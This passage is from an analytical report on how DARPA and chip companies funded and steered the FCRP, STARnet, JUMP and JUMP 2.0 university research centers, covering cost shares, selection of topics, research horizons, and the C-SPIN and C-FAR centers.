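| 2006 | $9.6M | Five chip centers | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 2007 | $8.7M | $7.5M for the chip centers, $1.2M for Florida International University | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 2008 | $6.2M | Four unrelated earmarks | Office of the Secretary of Defense |
| 2010 | $4.0M | Two unrelated earmarks | Office of the Secretary of Defense |

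GICUR's history supports the working group's 1996 worry about relying on federal money. The centers would have lost about $7 million in fiscal 2005 if Congress had accepted the department's request. That was about a quarter of their budget, assuming the total was still close to $29 million. JUMP would have lost $16 million a year if the government had withdrawn its 40 percent share.

In 2001 and 2002 the department said industry provided at least three dollars for each dollar from the Pentagon, which limits the government's share to 25 percent. But in 2005 it said the program required an industry match of "at least one-to-one", which would allow a government share of up to 50 percent.

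These statements are compatible, because a one-for-one match is a minimum and a program in which companies pay three times as much as the government meets it. In fiscal 2004, the companies paid about $3.50 for each dollar in the budget line, if that line included all the government's money. But the change of wording could also mean that the Pentagon had relaxed its terms. The $9.6 million for fiscal 2006 would imply a program of about $38 million at three to one, but the program could have been as small as $19 million at one to one. Without FCRP's total for that year, the companies' share is uncertain.

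The high budget for fiscal 2002 is harder to fit with the three-to-one ratio. At that ratio, industry would have had to pay at least $27.6 million for four centers, more than the companies appear to have paid for five centers two years later. The Pentagon may have spread the money over two years. Combined with the $3.5 million it requested for fiscal 2003, that would average $6.3 million a year and require about $19 million a year from the companies.

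The amounts for individual centers also need caution. Government and industry paid into a common pool, so some of these entries may have been little more than bookkeeping and not a judgment about each center's importance to the Pentagon. In fiscal 2006 they ranged from $1.2 million for UCLA to $2.6 million for Carnegie Mellon. The office's first plan for fiscal 2007 listed the entire amount for the centers under Georgia Tech, but a year later it divided the money among all five.

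### DARPA's own budget

By STARnet's later years, the government's money came from DARPA's budget for basic research. The agency budgeted $18 million for STARnet in each of fiscal 2016 and 2017, and requested $18 million for JUMP in fiscal 2018. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) shows that the amount stayed the same through the fiscal 2020 request.

That is 45 percent of a $40 million program, somewhat above the 40 percent DARPA announced. The difference may be money that went to something other than the centers, perhaps DARPA's own management and technical support. DARPA had budgeted $18 million a year, but MARCO received $15.5 million under the contract for STARnet's fifth year. If DARPA held back the same $2.5 million a year under JUMP, its contribution to the centers was again about 39 percent.

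JUMP added projects after 2018 even though its budget stayed flat. DARPA planned to expand the university teams in fiscal 2019 and add more projects in fiscal 2020, but it requested no extra money for either. The existing budget or additional company money therefore had to cover the new work.

### What a company's dues bought

The companies in JUMP were to pay about $24 million a year between them. DARPA's *JUMP* page names eleven. If they all paid the same, each contributed about $2.2 million a year for access to a $40 million program, which is leverage of about 18 to 1:

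$40 million ÷ ($24 million ÷ 11) = 11 × (40 ÷ 24) = 11 × 1.67 ≈ 18.3

The factor of 11 comes from pooling money with other companies, and the factor of 1.67 comes from DARPA's contribution. If eleven companies each put in $2.2 million, each gets access to $24 million of research, and DARPA's $16 million raises this to $40 million. For each dollar a company puts in, it gets access to research funded by ten dollars from other companies and about $7.30 from DARPA.

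The factor of 1.67 depends on DARPA paying in proportion to what the companies pay. If DARPA had offered $16 million regardless of what the companies paid, a company contributing $2.2 million could have had leverage of about 8 to 1 without any partners. DARPA had no reason to offer such terms, since it wanted the companies to share the cost.

If DARPA had left and the companies had kept their dues unchanged, each company would still have had leverage of 11 to 1, but the program would have shrunk to $24 million, enough for three or four centers of JUMP's usual size. To keep all six centers, each company would have had to pay $3.6 million.

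The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that companies paid equal dues. Companies as different as Intel and EMD Performance Materials may have paid very different amounts. A company that paid $5 million would have had leverage of 8 to 1, and one that paid $500,000 would have had leverage of 80 to 1. The number of companies is also uncertain, since DARPA may not have named them all. With thirteen companies, the average payment would have been about $1.8 million and the average leverage about 22 to 1.

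Higher leverage does not necessarily mean more research. Suppose a twelfth company had joined JUMP and the sponsors had used its money to reduce the other companies' dues, keeping the budget at $40 million. Each company would have paid $2 million instead of $2.2 million, and leverage would have risen to 20 to 1, but the universities would have received the same amount.

Access to a $40 million program is also worth less than $40 million to any one company. A memory manufacturer might care mainly about CRISP, the center on memory and processing. An average JUMP center cost about $6.7 million a year, so the useful leverage on that company's $2.2 million would be closer to 3 to 1. With the same money, it could have paid for six to nine projects of the size SRC later expected in JUMP 2.0, chosen the topics itself and perhaps kept the results from its competitors.

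Eleven companies can all use the same paper or chip-testing method, but only one can hire a particular graduate. The 18 to 1 figure therefore overstates what a company got if it joined mainly to recruit, because it would be competing with the other members for students.

Even with these deductions, joining could be a good bargain for research that no single company would pay for. A company that would otherwise have spent nothing on research on computing inside memory chips got a center on the subject for a third of the center's cost, and access to five other centers.

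### Whether the money was new

FCRP's sponsors promised money for new research, in line with DARPA's 1996 condition, but did not explain in their announcements how anyone would check where the money came from.

Whether FCRP paid for additional research depends on what the same funders would have done without the program, which nobody can observe directly. Comparing university budgets before and after 1998 would not answer the question because, as SSTI noted, the traditional sources of research money were shrinking at the time. If those sources had cut $50 million and FCRP had added $29 million, total funding would have fallen, yet everything the program paid for might still have been additional.

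#### The government's money

Budget documents give some clues about the government's side. The $7 million that Congress added for fiscal 2005 was new to GICUR, since the department had asked for nothing. The Office of the Secretary of Defense listed the $8 million for fiscal 2007 among Congress's additions, but noted that it was a transfer from another line of the defense research budget. That line was probably DARPA's basic research budget, which was due to take over the program. If so, Congress moved money for the centers back to GICUR without changing the Pentagon's total spending on research.

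JUMP also increased funding by less than the announced $200 million suggested. About $80 million of that was to come from DARPA over five years, but the agency was already budgeting $18 million a year for STARnet, and JUMP took over the same amount when STARnet ended. DARPA's spending on university chip centers therefore did not rise from the year before. It may still have been higher than it would have been without JUMP, because DARPA could have moved the money to other work when STARnet expired.

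There is little sign that DARPA cut other electronics research to pay for JUMP. Its budget for basic research in electronics rose from $36.8 million in fiscal 2016 to $69 million in fiscal 2018. The 2018 figure includes $15.5 million for two programs previously listed under another heading, but even without them the budget rose to $53.5 million. STARnet took up almost half of the electronics budget in 2016, while JUMP took up about a quarter in 2018. DARPA spent the additional money on other electronics research, partly on new programs for materials and chip design. These figures do not cover university grants from the Army, Navy and Air Force, which might have fallen for reasons connected with the centers.

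#### The companies' money

Much less is public about the companies. SRC and its members do not appear to have published how much each company gave directly to universities before and after joining a joint program. A company could have cut those grants, or its payments to SRC's other programs, without outsiders noticing.

Together, the companies paid an estimated $22.5 million into the centers in fiscal 2004, if GICUR held all the government's money that year. Their 60 percent of STARnet came to about $23 million a year, and their part of JUMP was about $24 million a year. Over the same period, the government's yearly contribution rose from $6.5 million to about $16 million. The government therefore supplied about $9.5 million of the $11 million increase in the yearly budget. Consumer prices rose by about a third in those years, so the companies' contribution lost roughly a fifth of its purchasing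 power.

These estimates give little support, at least for the period after 2004, to the common argument that sharing costs attracts private money. When the government paid more, the companies as a group neither raised nor cut their total payments in dollars, though some of them might have left without the extra federal money. Several left between STARnet and JUMP, and others took their place. If DARPA made a separate contribution in 2004, the companies paid less than $22.5 million then and their later increase was larger.

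The companies may be paying more under JUMP 2.0. If the program costs $46 million to $49 million a year and DARPA still pays $18 million of that, the companies pay $28 million to $31 million.

In 1996, before the program began, industry's working group was willing to have companies pay 80 percent of a $60 million network. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 75 percent. Companies willing to pay that much probably wanted the research for its own sake, and might have funded a smaller version without the government. If so, the government's money bought a larger program and a say in running it, but may not have determined whether the centers existed at all.

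The number of people in the centers is a poor guide to how much the money added. By 2017, DARPA counted about 188 faculty researchers and 628 students in STARnet, which was 30 percent more faculty and 57 percent more students than the sponsors had announced in 2013. The program's reported total funding rose by only 4 percent. Some of the later students were probably working partly on other grants, or had only a small part of their costs covered by STARnet. Counting all of them as trained by the program would credit it with work that other funders also paid for.

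#### New York State's contribution

New York State also helped fund the interconnect center. Three of the center's six original universities were in the state: Cornell, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and the State University of New York at Albany. SSTI's 1998 list of funders did not include the state, and the size of its contribution is unclear.

New York's involvement shows that a center could attract a funder from outside the partnership. The state's money raised leverage for the companies and the Pentagon, which gained access to a larger center without paying more. The state's involvement is weaker evidence that its money was additional, because New York has its own reasons to support its universities and might have funded the same laboratories through another program. To count the contribution as additional, one would need to know what the state had planned for those universities before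 the center opened and whether it cut their other grants afterwards.

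## Who chose the research topics

Industry and DARPA together chose the centers' broad subjects, and professors had wide latitude within them. The subjects changed a great deal even while the government's share of the funding stayed the same, so the rise in that share over the years can't be the only reason they changed.

Sponsors can control research topics by writing the list of subjects open to proposals, selecting the centers, or redirecting the work after the award. Control at one stage doesn't guarantee control at another. If the list omits chip security, few teams will propose work on it, so even selectors who care about security will have little to choose from. If a sponsor writes the list but has no say after the award, a center may drift toward other subjects.

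### Writing the list

In FCRP's early years the list came mostly from industry, since each center covered an area of its roadmap. By 2012 the sponsors wanted research beyond the roadmap. In DARPA's *Focused Center Research Program (FCRP) Research Announcement* (2012), the call for proposals that led to STARnet, they listed seven areas in two groups:

- **Complex systems:** high-speed analog and wireless electronics; networks of sensors, including those in vehicles; highly parallel computers made with standard CMOS technology; and tools for designing and checking chips
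- **Technologies beyond CMOS:** new materials; devices and sensors that use quantum effects; and circuits and computers built from new kinds of device

The sponsors gave all seven areas equal technical importance and let a team cover more than one. They also stated some preferences within areas. For example, they favored ideas for quantum devices with a clear path to stable use, such as devices that work at room temperature. This put a professor whose device worked only near absolute zero at a disadvantage even before review.

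DARPA and industry each supplied a source for JUMP 2.0's list of research topics. DARPA (2021) named five challenges from SRC's Decadal Plan: better analog hardware, more memory and storage, too little communication capacity for the data that people and machines produce, security weaknesses in connected AI systems, and the growing energy use of computing. All but security have an obvious counterpart among the seven themes in the call, and a center could still work on security under one of those themes.

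DARPA said that it and the companies would settle the final themes after seeing the proposals, and SRC reserved the right to fund all, some or none of them. In the end, the sponsors kept all seven themes and chose one center for each.

### Selecting the centers

The 2012 and 2021 competitions followed nearly the same steps:

1. The sponsors published the list and held a workshop for interested universities.
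2. Each team submitted a white paper, a short outline of its proposed center.
3. The companies and DARPA reviewed the white papers and invited the most promising teams to write full proposals, with advice on how to improve them.
4. The invited teams submitted full proposals.
5. The Governing Council selected the winners.

The schedule for JUMP 2.0 was about ten weeks longer, and the sponsors used most of the extra time for their own reviews. Teams had more time for the white paper but less for the full proposal.

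| Stage | 2012 call | 2021 call |
|---|---|---|
| Teams write white papers | 53 days | 75 days |
| Sponsors review white papers | 24 days | 49 days |
| Invited teams write full proposals | 67 days | 58 days |
| Sponsors select the centers | 31 days | 62 days |
| Total | 175 days | 244 days |

Sponsors could influence a center's content most easily at the invitation stage. Suppose a team proposes a center on faster optical links, and the reviewers reply that their companies care more about links that use less power. The team can ignore the advice, but it will probably rewrite its plan because the same sponsors will judge the full proposal. The topic will then have changed before the Council votes.

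The advice could also change who was on the team. In 2012 the sponsors gave invited teams a chance to discuss merging. In 2021 SRC let a team name at most half of its faculty in the white paper, and no more than ten people. It also accepted two-page proposals for single projects from groups of one to three researchers. The sponsors would not fund these projects separately, but they passed the names of promising applicants to the invited teams, which could add them. This helped researchers without the right connections and let the sponsors suggest people and projects to a center's director.

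In 2012 the selection of centers changed the balance of research topics. The sponsors had named seven areas but funded six centers. Judging by the descriptions on DARPA's web page *STARnet*, no center focused mainly on analog and wireless electronics or on design tools, though some may have done work in these areas.

MARCO also supports a Science Advisory Board. The board's name suggests it gives technical advice and leaves the decision to the Council, but neither call states who sits on it or whether its members rank the proposals.

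### The selection criteria

Both calls rank the criteria from most to least important:

| Rank | 2012 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scientific and technical merit | Scientific and technical merit |
| 2 | Ingenuity, novelty and impact of the center and its "new frontier projects" | Ingenuity, novelty and impact of the center |
| 3 | Potential contribution to the consortium's missions | Impact on the needs of the industry sponsors and DARPA |
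| 4 | Capabilities of the researchers | Capabilities of the researchers |
| 5 | Cost effectiveness and realism | Broadening participation |
| 6 | – | Cost effectiveness and realism |

The third criterion changed from the consortium's missions to the sponsors' needs. The new wording may only have made explicit that the research served both commercial and military goals, which the missions already covered because the 2012 consortium included DARPA. "Needs" does sound narrower, since a company might need a better memory chip within a few years, while the consortium's mission is to keep computing power growing for decades.

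The sponsors did not publish weights, so readers can tell little from the ranking about how much the third criterion counted. The published order for 2021 would fit weights of 21 percent for merit and 19 percent for the sponsors' needs, but also 60 percent for merit and 10 percent for needs. With the first set of weights, a proposal that met the sponsors' needs could easily beat one that had slightly more merit but did not meet them.

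### DARPA's role in the decision

In 2012 DARPA described itself as "a participating member of the Consortium". By 2018 it described JUMP's consortium as a group of industry partners that it had recruited with SRC. In the 2021 call, the consortium also consists of industrial participants and works "in cooperation with" DARPA.

The difference could matter because the consortium's Governing Council selects the centers in both calls. If only consortium members vote, DARPA had a vote on STARnet's centers but not on JUMP 2.0's. However, SRC wrote in 2021 that DARPA would help review the white papers and issue the invitations, and DARPA announced that it would help choose the final themes. DARPA therefore probably had some influence on the final choice.

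Neither SRC nor DARPA appears to have published the Council's voting rules, so it is unknown whether DARPA's voting rights changed. DARPA may have a vote, a veto or only an informal understanding with the companies, and a company that pays higher dues may have more votes.

DARPA's program managers have more freedom when they work alone. Fuchs's *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* draws on about fifty interviews with managers in DARPA's microelectronics office, company staff and professors. One manager recalled funding work on silicon-germanium, a material that chipmakers later used in processors. A professor showed him a graph with two data points. The manager asked for a third, received it by fax the next day and sent a small grant. He also called an IBM researcher who was studying the same effect and gave him about $2 million.

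In the joint program, the same idea would have had to fit a listed theme, become part of a center's work and win approval from a council of companies that might have doubted it. When DARPA funds research jointly, it gives up speed and discretion in exchange for the companies' money and advice.

DARPA's managers have emphasized military uses in their public statements. Linton Salmon, who ran JUMP for the agency, said in 2018 that the program's purpose was to produce the electronics the Defense Department would need between 2025 and 2030. He wanted soldiers to be better able to sense their surroundings, process information and communicate. These statements show what DARPA hoped to get from the program, but not whether it ever overruled the companies to do so.

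### Quotas for new and younger faculty

At least 25 percent of the faculty on any full proposal for JUMP 2.0 had to be first-time SRC researchers, and at least 25 percent had to be early in their careers. SRC defined early-career faculty as assistant or associate professors who were on the tenure track or had received tenure within the past three years. The 2012 announcement had no such quotas.

SRC wanted new ideas and new people, and said it aimed to support the best ideas, "not simply the most prominent universities". A program that has funded the same field since 1998 can easily come to rely on a group of professors who know its sponsors well. Reviewers may trust those professors more, and the professors learn what the sponsors like to hear.

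One person can count toward both quotas, which weakens them. A center with twenty professors needs five newcomers to SRC and five early-career researchers, but five newly hired assistant professors would satisfy both rules. The other fifteen could all be senior people with long histories at SRC. A newcomer to SRC can also be a famous professor whom other agencies have funded for decades. The quotas don't cover money or leadership, so a center could meet them and still give its newer members the smallest projects.

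### Rights to inventions

SRC promises its members intellectual property from the research, but the two calls do not state who owns an invention or on what terms a member may use it. The terms have probably changed little since FCRP, because JUMP 2.0 was to follow the earlier programs' contracting rules.

Under the 2021 call, each team had to name any existing intellectual property that could block the use of its results. For example, a university might hold a patent on a type of memory cell, and one of its professors might use center money to invent a faster way to read that cell. A member with the right to use the new method still couldn't sell a product without a license for the cell. If the sponsors know about the older patent in advance, they can negotiate or choose another team.

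Some evidence on patents comes from the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative (NRI), a separate SRC program that began in 2005 to find a replacement for the standard transistor. *Scaling Moore's Wall* (Khan 2017), a dissertation based on interviews and SRC's archives, reports that a Texas Instruments employee stationed at a university center was a co-inventor on six patents, nearly half of the NRI's total. He and a colleague from Intel said they limited their patenting to stay on good terms with the professors. Company staff who worked alongside students could have claimed a part in many more inventions, but the professors might then have stopped talking to them freely.

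### Redirecting work after the award

According to Khan, FCRP was partly a response to complaints from professors with SRC grants that they had too little academic freedom. It gave center leaders more freedom to set the direction of research. Yet for much of the following decade, FCRP's research stayed within silicon CMOS, the technology its sponsors already used. Khan attributes this to inertia and existing incentives.

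Jeff Welser of IBM, the NRI's first director, saw the same habit in professors he was asking to abandon the standard transistor. For the first couple of years, they kept proposing familiar transistors in new materials. When he repeated that he wanted something else, he recalled, they answered, "Yeah, yeah, but we don't believe you." SRC had rejected unusual ideas as impractical for years, and a new list of topics alone did not convince the professors that this had changed.

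Sponsors of the joint centers can redirect work at a midterm checkpoint. The 2012 call provided for changes within the centers, and the 2021 call broadened the wording to changes within "the Centers and program", which may also allow sponsors to move money between centers. JUMP 2.0 centers must also report in a way that lets sponsors compare the work with their own interests.

Few public accounts exist of a redirection inside the joint centers, but Khan describes one at the NRI. In 2011 the NRI's leaders asked its four centers to concentrate on fewer types of device. Without a new competition, the center at the State University of New York at Albany went from 21 lead researchers at eleven universities, working on four types, to 14 at seven universities, working on two.

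The NRI's sponsors also steered research in gentler ways. From 2009, a team led by researchers from a university center and IBM compared the proposed devices by speed, energy use and size. Some professors feared the sponsors would use the results to end their projects, but later said the comparison had helped them understand the industry's problems, and they changed their designs. Company staff stationed at the centers also advised the professors on their research, which several participants described as "providing focus". Early on, some professors resented the loss of freedom.

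These accounts may understate the pressure. Khan found that professors who had taken NRI money were reluctant to discuss the demands that came with it, perhaps because they hoped to apply again.

### How the themes changed

The table groups the centers by main subject, although many worked on more than one. For FCRP it covers only the five centers open in 2004. An asterisk marks subjects that match a specific military use named by DARPA or in the 2021 call, such as radar, sensing or communications. The unmarked subjects also serve military needs, but less specifically, because almost any weapon can use a better processor.

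| Main subject | FCRP (2004) | STARnet | JUMP | JUMP 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and devices | MIT, UCLA | FAME, C-SPIN, LEAST | ASCENT | SUPREME |
| Wiring and packaging | Georgia Tech | – | ASCENT | CHIMES |
| Circuits and design methods | Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon | – | ADA | – |
| Computer architecture and AI hardware | – | C-FAR, SONIC | C-BRIC | CoCoSys |
| Memory and storage | – | – | CRISP | PRISM |
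| Distributed computing | – | TerraSwarm | CONIX | ACE |
| Communications* | – | – | ComSenTer | CUbiC |
| Sensing* | – | – | ComSenTer | CogniSense |

The five FCRP centers open in 2004 worked on chip components or design methods. STARnet kept half of its centers on materials and devices but looked for alternatives to standard silicon circuits. JUMP turned to complete systems, with four application centers and two technology centers. SRC classed five of JUMP 2.0's themes, including memory and storage, as systems and two as technology.

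JUMP 2.0 continued most of JUMP's research subjects under new center names. Its sponsors split communications from sensing and devices from packaging, and design methods no longer had their own center.

None of the centers in the table before JUMP was devoted to the subjects with the clearest military use, though some related work had started earlier. The National Research Council said FCRP's Carnegie Mellon center wanted circuits that could send billions of bits per second wirelessly, and the 2012 call included wireless electronics and sensors. DARPA did not have to introduce these subjects in 2018, but it may have helped make them more prominent.

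### Whether topics followed the money

One explanation for these changes is that whoever pays more chooses the topics. The argument has four premises:

- Government and industry wanted different topics.
- The government's share of the funding rose.
- The topics moved toward what the government wanted.
- The larger share caused the move.

The government's share did rise, from about a quarter to about 40 percent. The other premises are weaker.

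In 1996 industry wanted answers to problems on its roadmap, while DARPA wanted some work outside it. But two of STARnet's eight companies and three of the eleven named for JUMP were defense contractors, whose interests may have been closer to DARPA's than to a memory manufacturer's. If all companies paid equal dues, DARPA and the defense contractors together provided about 55 percent of the money for STARnet and 56 percent for JUMP, so DARPA's share alone understates how much of the money came from defense.

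By STARnet's time, chip companies also wanted research outside the roadmap, a goal DARPA had pressed for in 1996. SRC had started small programs on replacements for CMOS in 1999 and 2000, and the industry's trade association had approved the NRI in 2004.

STARnet's focus on unfamiliar materials and devices fits the idea that DARPA gained influence as its share of the funding grew. Under JUMP, the number of centers devoted to materials and devices fell from three to one, while memory, communications and sensing gained prominence. DARPA's share can't explain this second change, because it was about 40 percent in both programs.

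A defender of the argument could reply that DARPA might have had the same influence in 2013 and 2018 but wanted different things, since a funding share determines only whose wishes count. DARPA's priorities do change. Fuchs found that after a new director arrived in 2001, the share of DARPA's money going to university researchers fell by nearly half, and managers focused more on bringing technology into military use. This reply saves the argument but makes it hard to test, because any change in topics could then reflect a change in what DARPA wanted.

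The NRI shows that the larger funder does not always choose the research topics. When the trade association approved the program, it hoped the government would pay 90 percent and industry 10 percent, but industry still planned to lead it. Industry researchers had helped organize the workshops that identified thirteen lines of research, and the NRI's planners adopted five of them. The companies helped form the first centers in their home states, and the program's leaders chose directors who knew the industry well, including two who had each held more than 25 SRC contracts.

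The 90 percent was only a target, and the centers started without federal money. NIST began to contribute in 2007, at $2.75 million a year, while each member company paid about $1 million. State governments and universities also paid. The plan shows that industry expected to direct a program that others would mostly fund, but not that it would have kept control if the government had paid 90 percent.

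A smaller part of the NRI did reach that ratio. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid 90 percent of the cost of some projects it funded jointly with the companies. These projects covered a wider range of subjects than the centers, and company researchers mostly saw them only at annual reviews. This partly supports the argument, since industry was less involved where it paid less. But the NRI's leaders also wanted these projects to broaden the program, so the looser control was partly deliberate.

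FCRP is evidence to the contrary. DARPA issued the first two calls and reviewed proposals together with industry when the government was due to pay only a quarter of the funding. By 2012 the government was paying a larger share, and DARPA still chose centers jointly with industry. A funder may need to pay enough to join the selection committee, but may gain little more control by paying another 15 percentage points.

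**Other causes.** Several other changes happened as the government's share rose, and each could have produced similar themes:

- Chips stopped improving in the usual way. In 2003 the roadmap's authors expected processor speeds to rise from about 3 gigahertz to 53 gigahertz by 2018. Heat prevented this, and manufacturers put several processors on one chip. That made new architectures and devices more valuable to companies and the military alike.
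- The roadmap ended in 2016. JUMP's sponsors couldn't rely on a current industry schedule in the way FCRP's had.
- The industry consolidated. Khan cites a count of 29 companies with factories at the leading edge in 2001 and 8 in 2015. SRC also lost members, and some of those that remained earmarked part of their SRC money for projects they had picked themselves. With fewer companies working on the same manufacturing problems, applications may have become easier to agree on.
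- Other programs supplied topics. DARPA spent $80 million on research beyond silicon in 2005 and 2006, but by 2012 it had shifted toward quantum computing. After that, most of its money for replacing CMOS went through STARnet. Several NRI projects also moved into STARnet's centers.

STARnet's device research grew out of both DARPA's programs and an industry-led one. Communications of the ACM reported that STARnet and the NRI shared the general aim of continuing to improve chips without shrinking their parts, though different government agencies helped fund them.

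Records of disagreements on the Governing Council would be a better test of DARPA's influence than the themes. If companies and DARPA had ranked the proposals separately, the rankings would show whose favorites won and whether DARPA's won more often after its share of the funding increased. Without such records, the evidence fits two explanations equally well: DARPA's money bought it more influence, or both sides changed their minds for the same technical reasons.

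## Research for the long term and research useful to members

The sponsors of the joint centers wanted research that was years away from a product but still useful to the companies paying for it. Five-year awards gave professors time to work on distant problems, while yearly reviews, company liaisons and a midterm checkpoint kept them aware of the member companies' needs. Accounts of two STARnet centers show no clear shift toward short-term work, but these accounts are few and come largely from the centers themselves.

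### Time horizon and member relevance

A project's time horizon is separate from its relevance to members, which depends on how much its results would change what members make, buy or decide to study, and on how many members they would affect. A switch that used a hundredth of a transistor's energy might be fifteen years from production and still matter to every chipmaker, because heat limits them all. Short-term work can also be irrelevant to members, such as a tool that could be ready next month but lays out a type of chip none of them makes anymore.

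Long-term research may even be more relevant to the whole membership than short-term research, because companies' needs differ most close to production. It conflicts with a member's needs when that member has an urgent problem of its own. An engineer who has to fix a memory chip this year gains nothing from the new switch, and the company may send that engineer to the center's meetings.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, observed that universities face calls to do more of the kind of "long-term use-driven research" that corporate laboratories used to do. DARPA has a similar ideal. According to *Breakthroughs in science*, from the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research, the agency's model is to support projects that both advance basic knowledge and meet a practical need, a combination known as Pasteur's Quadrant.

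### The stated horizon

In the 2012 call that led to STARnet, the sponsors asked for exploratory research "beyond the horizons" of the industry roadmap, but they didn't specify how many years ahead the program as a whole should look. The 2003 roadmap covered fifteen years. If the 2012 roadmap did too, research literally beyond its horizon would first be used after about 2027. The sponsors were probably thinking of subjects more than dates, because in the same call DARPA listed design tools for technologies expected within ten years. When STARnet launched, DARPA's program manager, Jeffrey Rogers, spoke of ideas for "the next several decades".

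Companies and universities also gave target dates for the research. Associated Press' *U-M researchers work to develop computers of 2025* (2013) reported that C-FAR, the architecture center at Michigan, was to design computers for twelve years later. *Joint University Microelectronics Program (JUMP)* (Salmon, 2018) describes JUMP's mission as extending the economics of Moore's Law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, through 2040. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Collaboration Towards Decadal Plan Goals Advances and Challenges in Semiconductor Design* (2022) describes ADA, the JUMP center at Michigan, as working toward the decade from 2030 to 2040.

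SRC's 2021 call for JUMP 2.0 gave the whole program a horizon of 8 to 12 years, with commercial and military use expected between 2030 and 2035. The call referred to the Decadal Plan instead of the ITRS, which SRC had referred to in 2012 and which had since ended. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Questions and Answers from SIA/SRC Webinar on the Decadal Plan for Semiconductors* (2020) explains that the plan, unlike the ITRS, names large shifts that research must address over the next decade but to which nobody could yet identify a path. The plan sets goals without the ITRS's schedule, which may be why SRC stated the horizon in years.

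| Stated in | Program or center | Expected use | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Berkeley-led center (FCRP) | – | 8–12 |
| 2012 | Design tools in the STARnet call | About 2022 | About 10 |
| 2013 | C-FAR (STARnet) | 2025 | 12 |
| 2018 | JUMP, for military electronics | 2025–2030 | 7–12 |
| 2021 | JUMP 2.0 | 2030–2035 | 8–12 |

The range for JUMP 2.0, 8 to 12 years, is the same one that the Berkeley-led center gave in 1999. The horizon may really have been that stable, but the range is also convenient to promise, since it is too far off to compete with a member's products and still near enough to interest its managers.

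These figures apply at the start of a program. When the JUMP 2.0 centers opened in January 2023, the period of expected use was about 7 to 12 years away, and it will be 2 to 7 years away when their awards end. A project aimed at the early end of that period will therefore be less than five years from use, the minimum DARPA wanted in 1996, while the center is still funding it.

### How the rules affect the research

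In both calls, the sponsors said the awards lasted five years to accommodate students' education and leave enough time for discovery. An engineering doctorate takes about five years, so a professor can give a new student a risky problem and expect the money to last until the thesis. With a one-year grant, the professor would be safer choosing a problem that produces a paper before the renewal.

The protection is incomplete because awards run for "up to" five years and the size of the budget depends on progress and available funds. A student who joined a JUMP 2.0 center in September 2024 had only three years and four months of the five-year term left.

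The checkpoint comes after two and a half years, halfway through the five-year award. Centers don't have to compete for their awards again at that point, so they can take risks without expecting a rival to replace them, but individual projects can still lose their funding. SRC also asked JUMP 2.0 applicants to state clearly what they would accomplish in the first three years, which gives teams a reason to have results by the checkpoint. A materials group might need two years just to learn how to measure a new compound, so a working device made from a familiar compound would look better at the review.

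Sponsors could also use the checkpoint to shift research toward the longer term, by dropping work that had come too close to production. The published rules allow shifts toward either shorter-term or longer-term work, so the checkpoint's effect depends on what the people making the decision want.

Liaisons put pressure on the research more regularly than the checkpoint does. At the ADA Center, students presented their work every Wednesday in online meetings that liaisons and other interested sponsors could attend. The center also kept a directory where companies could look for interns and permanent staff. ADA had about 130 graduate students, so each could not have presented often, but they knew that their audience included possible employers.

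That audience could improve long-term research. An engineer from a chipmaker might tell a student that her new memory cell needs a temperature no factory can use, and save her a year of work. But the same engineer might be bored by a question that will take fifteen years to answer, and the student might drop it for something he finds more interesting. Nobody would have ordered the change, and there would be no record of it.

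DARPA also hoped to find ideas for its own programs in the centers. Salmon presented a timeline from 2013 to 2018 connecting STARnet's subjects with DARPA programs, including ones on chip security and three-dimensional chips. Starting a DARPA program is a much earlier step than selling a product, but the agency was still looking for results it could use within the life of a center.

### What each side got from the compromise

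The companies learned about technologies that few of them would have studied alone. Some of the benefit came long before any product, because long-term research can affect decisions a company has to make now. If a center tests a dozen materials and finds that ten don't work, a member can avoid those ten in its own laboratory the following year.

Joint centers gave DARPA's managers a regular way to learn what work they could leave to industry. The design-software company Cadence reported on a talk about working with DARPA, given while JUMP was forming. According to that report, the agency wanted to know what companies already had in their "short window" so that it could build on that work and not repeat it.

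Professors got advice from people who knew how factories worked and several years of funding. In return, they spent time in meetings and gave up some freedom. Under STARnet's mission statement, which Salmon reproduced, industry and government provided strategic guidance and the universities handled management. A sponsor could therefore say that low-power memory mattered without telling a professor which experiment to run.

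### C-SPIN and C-FAR

C-SPIN and C-FAR both opened in 2013 under STARnet but took almost opposite approaches. C-SPIN, at the University of Minnesota, aimed to store and process information using the spin of electrons, which makes a tiny magnet point up or down, instead of electric current. C-FAR aimed to make better computers from ordinary CMOS transistors. The University of Virginia's *U.Va. Computer Scientists, Partners Seek New Ways to Ramp Up Computing Power* lists more efficient handling of massive data sets among three linked challenges.

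C-FAR was to design the computers of 2025. Lotti (2015), in *Putting a New Spin on Computers*, wrote that if C-SPIN succeeded, the computers of 2025 could be ten times faster than existing ones and use one percent of the energy. C-SPIN's research was riskier despite having the same time horizon, because it depended on materials that nobody had found yet, while C-FAR could count on manufacturers to keep making smaller transistors.

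#### C-SPIN's first two years

C-SPIN planned to cover everything from materials to complete computers. According to Purdue University's *Purdue researchers designing devices that use 'electron spin' in computing platforms* (2013), Purdue's team was to design and model, from the beginning, both devices and the ways to assemble them.

After two years, according to Lotti's *A New Spin on Computer Technology*, the researchers had developed and tested dozens of materials, discarded many and kept a few for further study. In 2013, one researcher noticed by chance that gadolinium oxide combined with cobalt could switch with very little energy. A colleague worked out why, and the combination became one of the center's main subjects, though a plan built around deadlines would not have included it.

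Spin-based memory was much closer to use than spin-based processors. Companies already sold short-term memory of this kind, but it was slow and expensive. C-SPIN put a lot of resources into magnetic tunnel junctions, small magnetic devices that can each store a bit. *Manipulating the "spin" of electrons on nanomagnets* (Lotti, 2015) shows junctions that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had patterned on a film from the University of Arizona. For processors, the center had mostly produced designs and models.

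The center's early attention to memory looks more like a reasonable research plan than a retreat from its original aim, even though memory was the part that members could sell soonest. Processors needed models before anyone could sensibly build them. The center planned to start testing materials for processors in its third year, perhaps with some prototypes, which would have moved the work further into its hardest problem.

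C-SPIN's director, Jian-Ping Wang, expected affordable spin-based memory within five years and an almost entirely spin-based computer ten years after that. Counting from 2015, that would put the computer at about 2030, though Lotti put it at 2035. The center was therefore working on results 5 to 20 years away, and an average horizon would not accurately describe either its memory research or its processor research.

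#### The checkpoint and what followed

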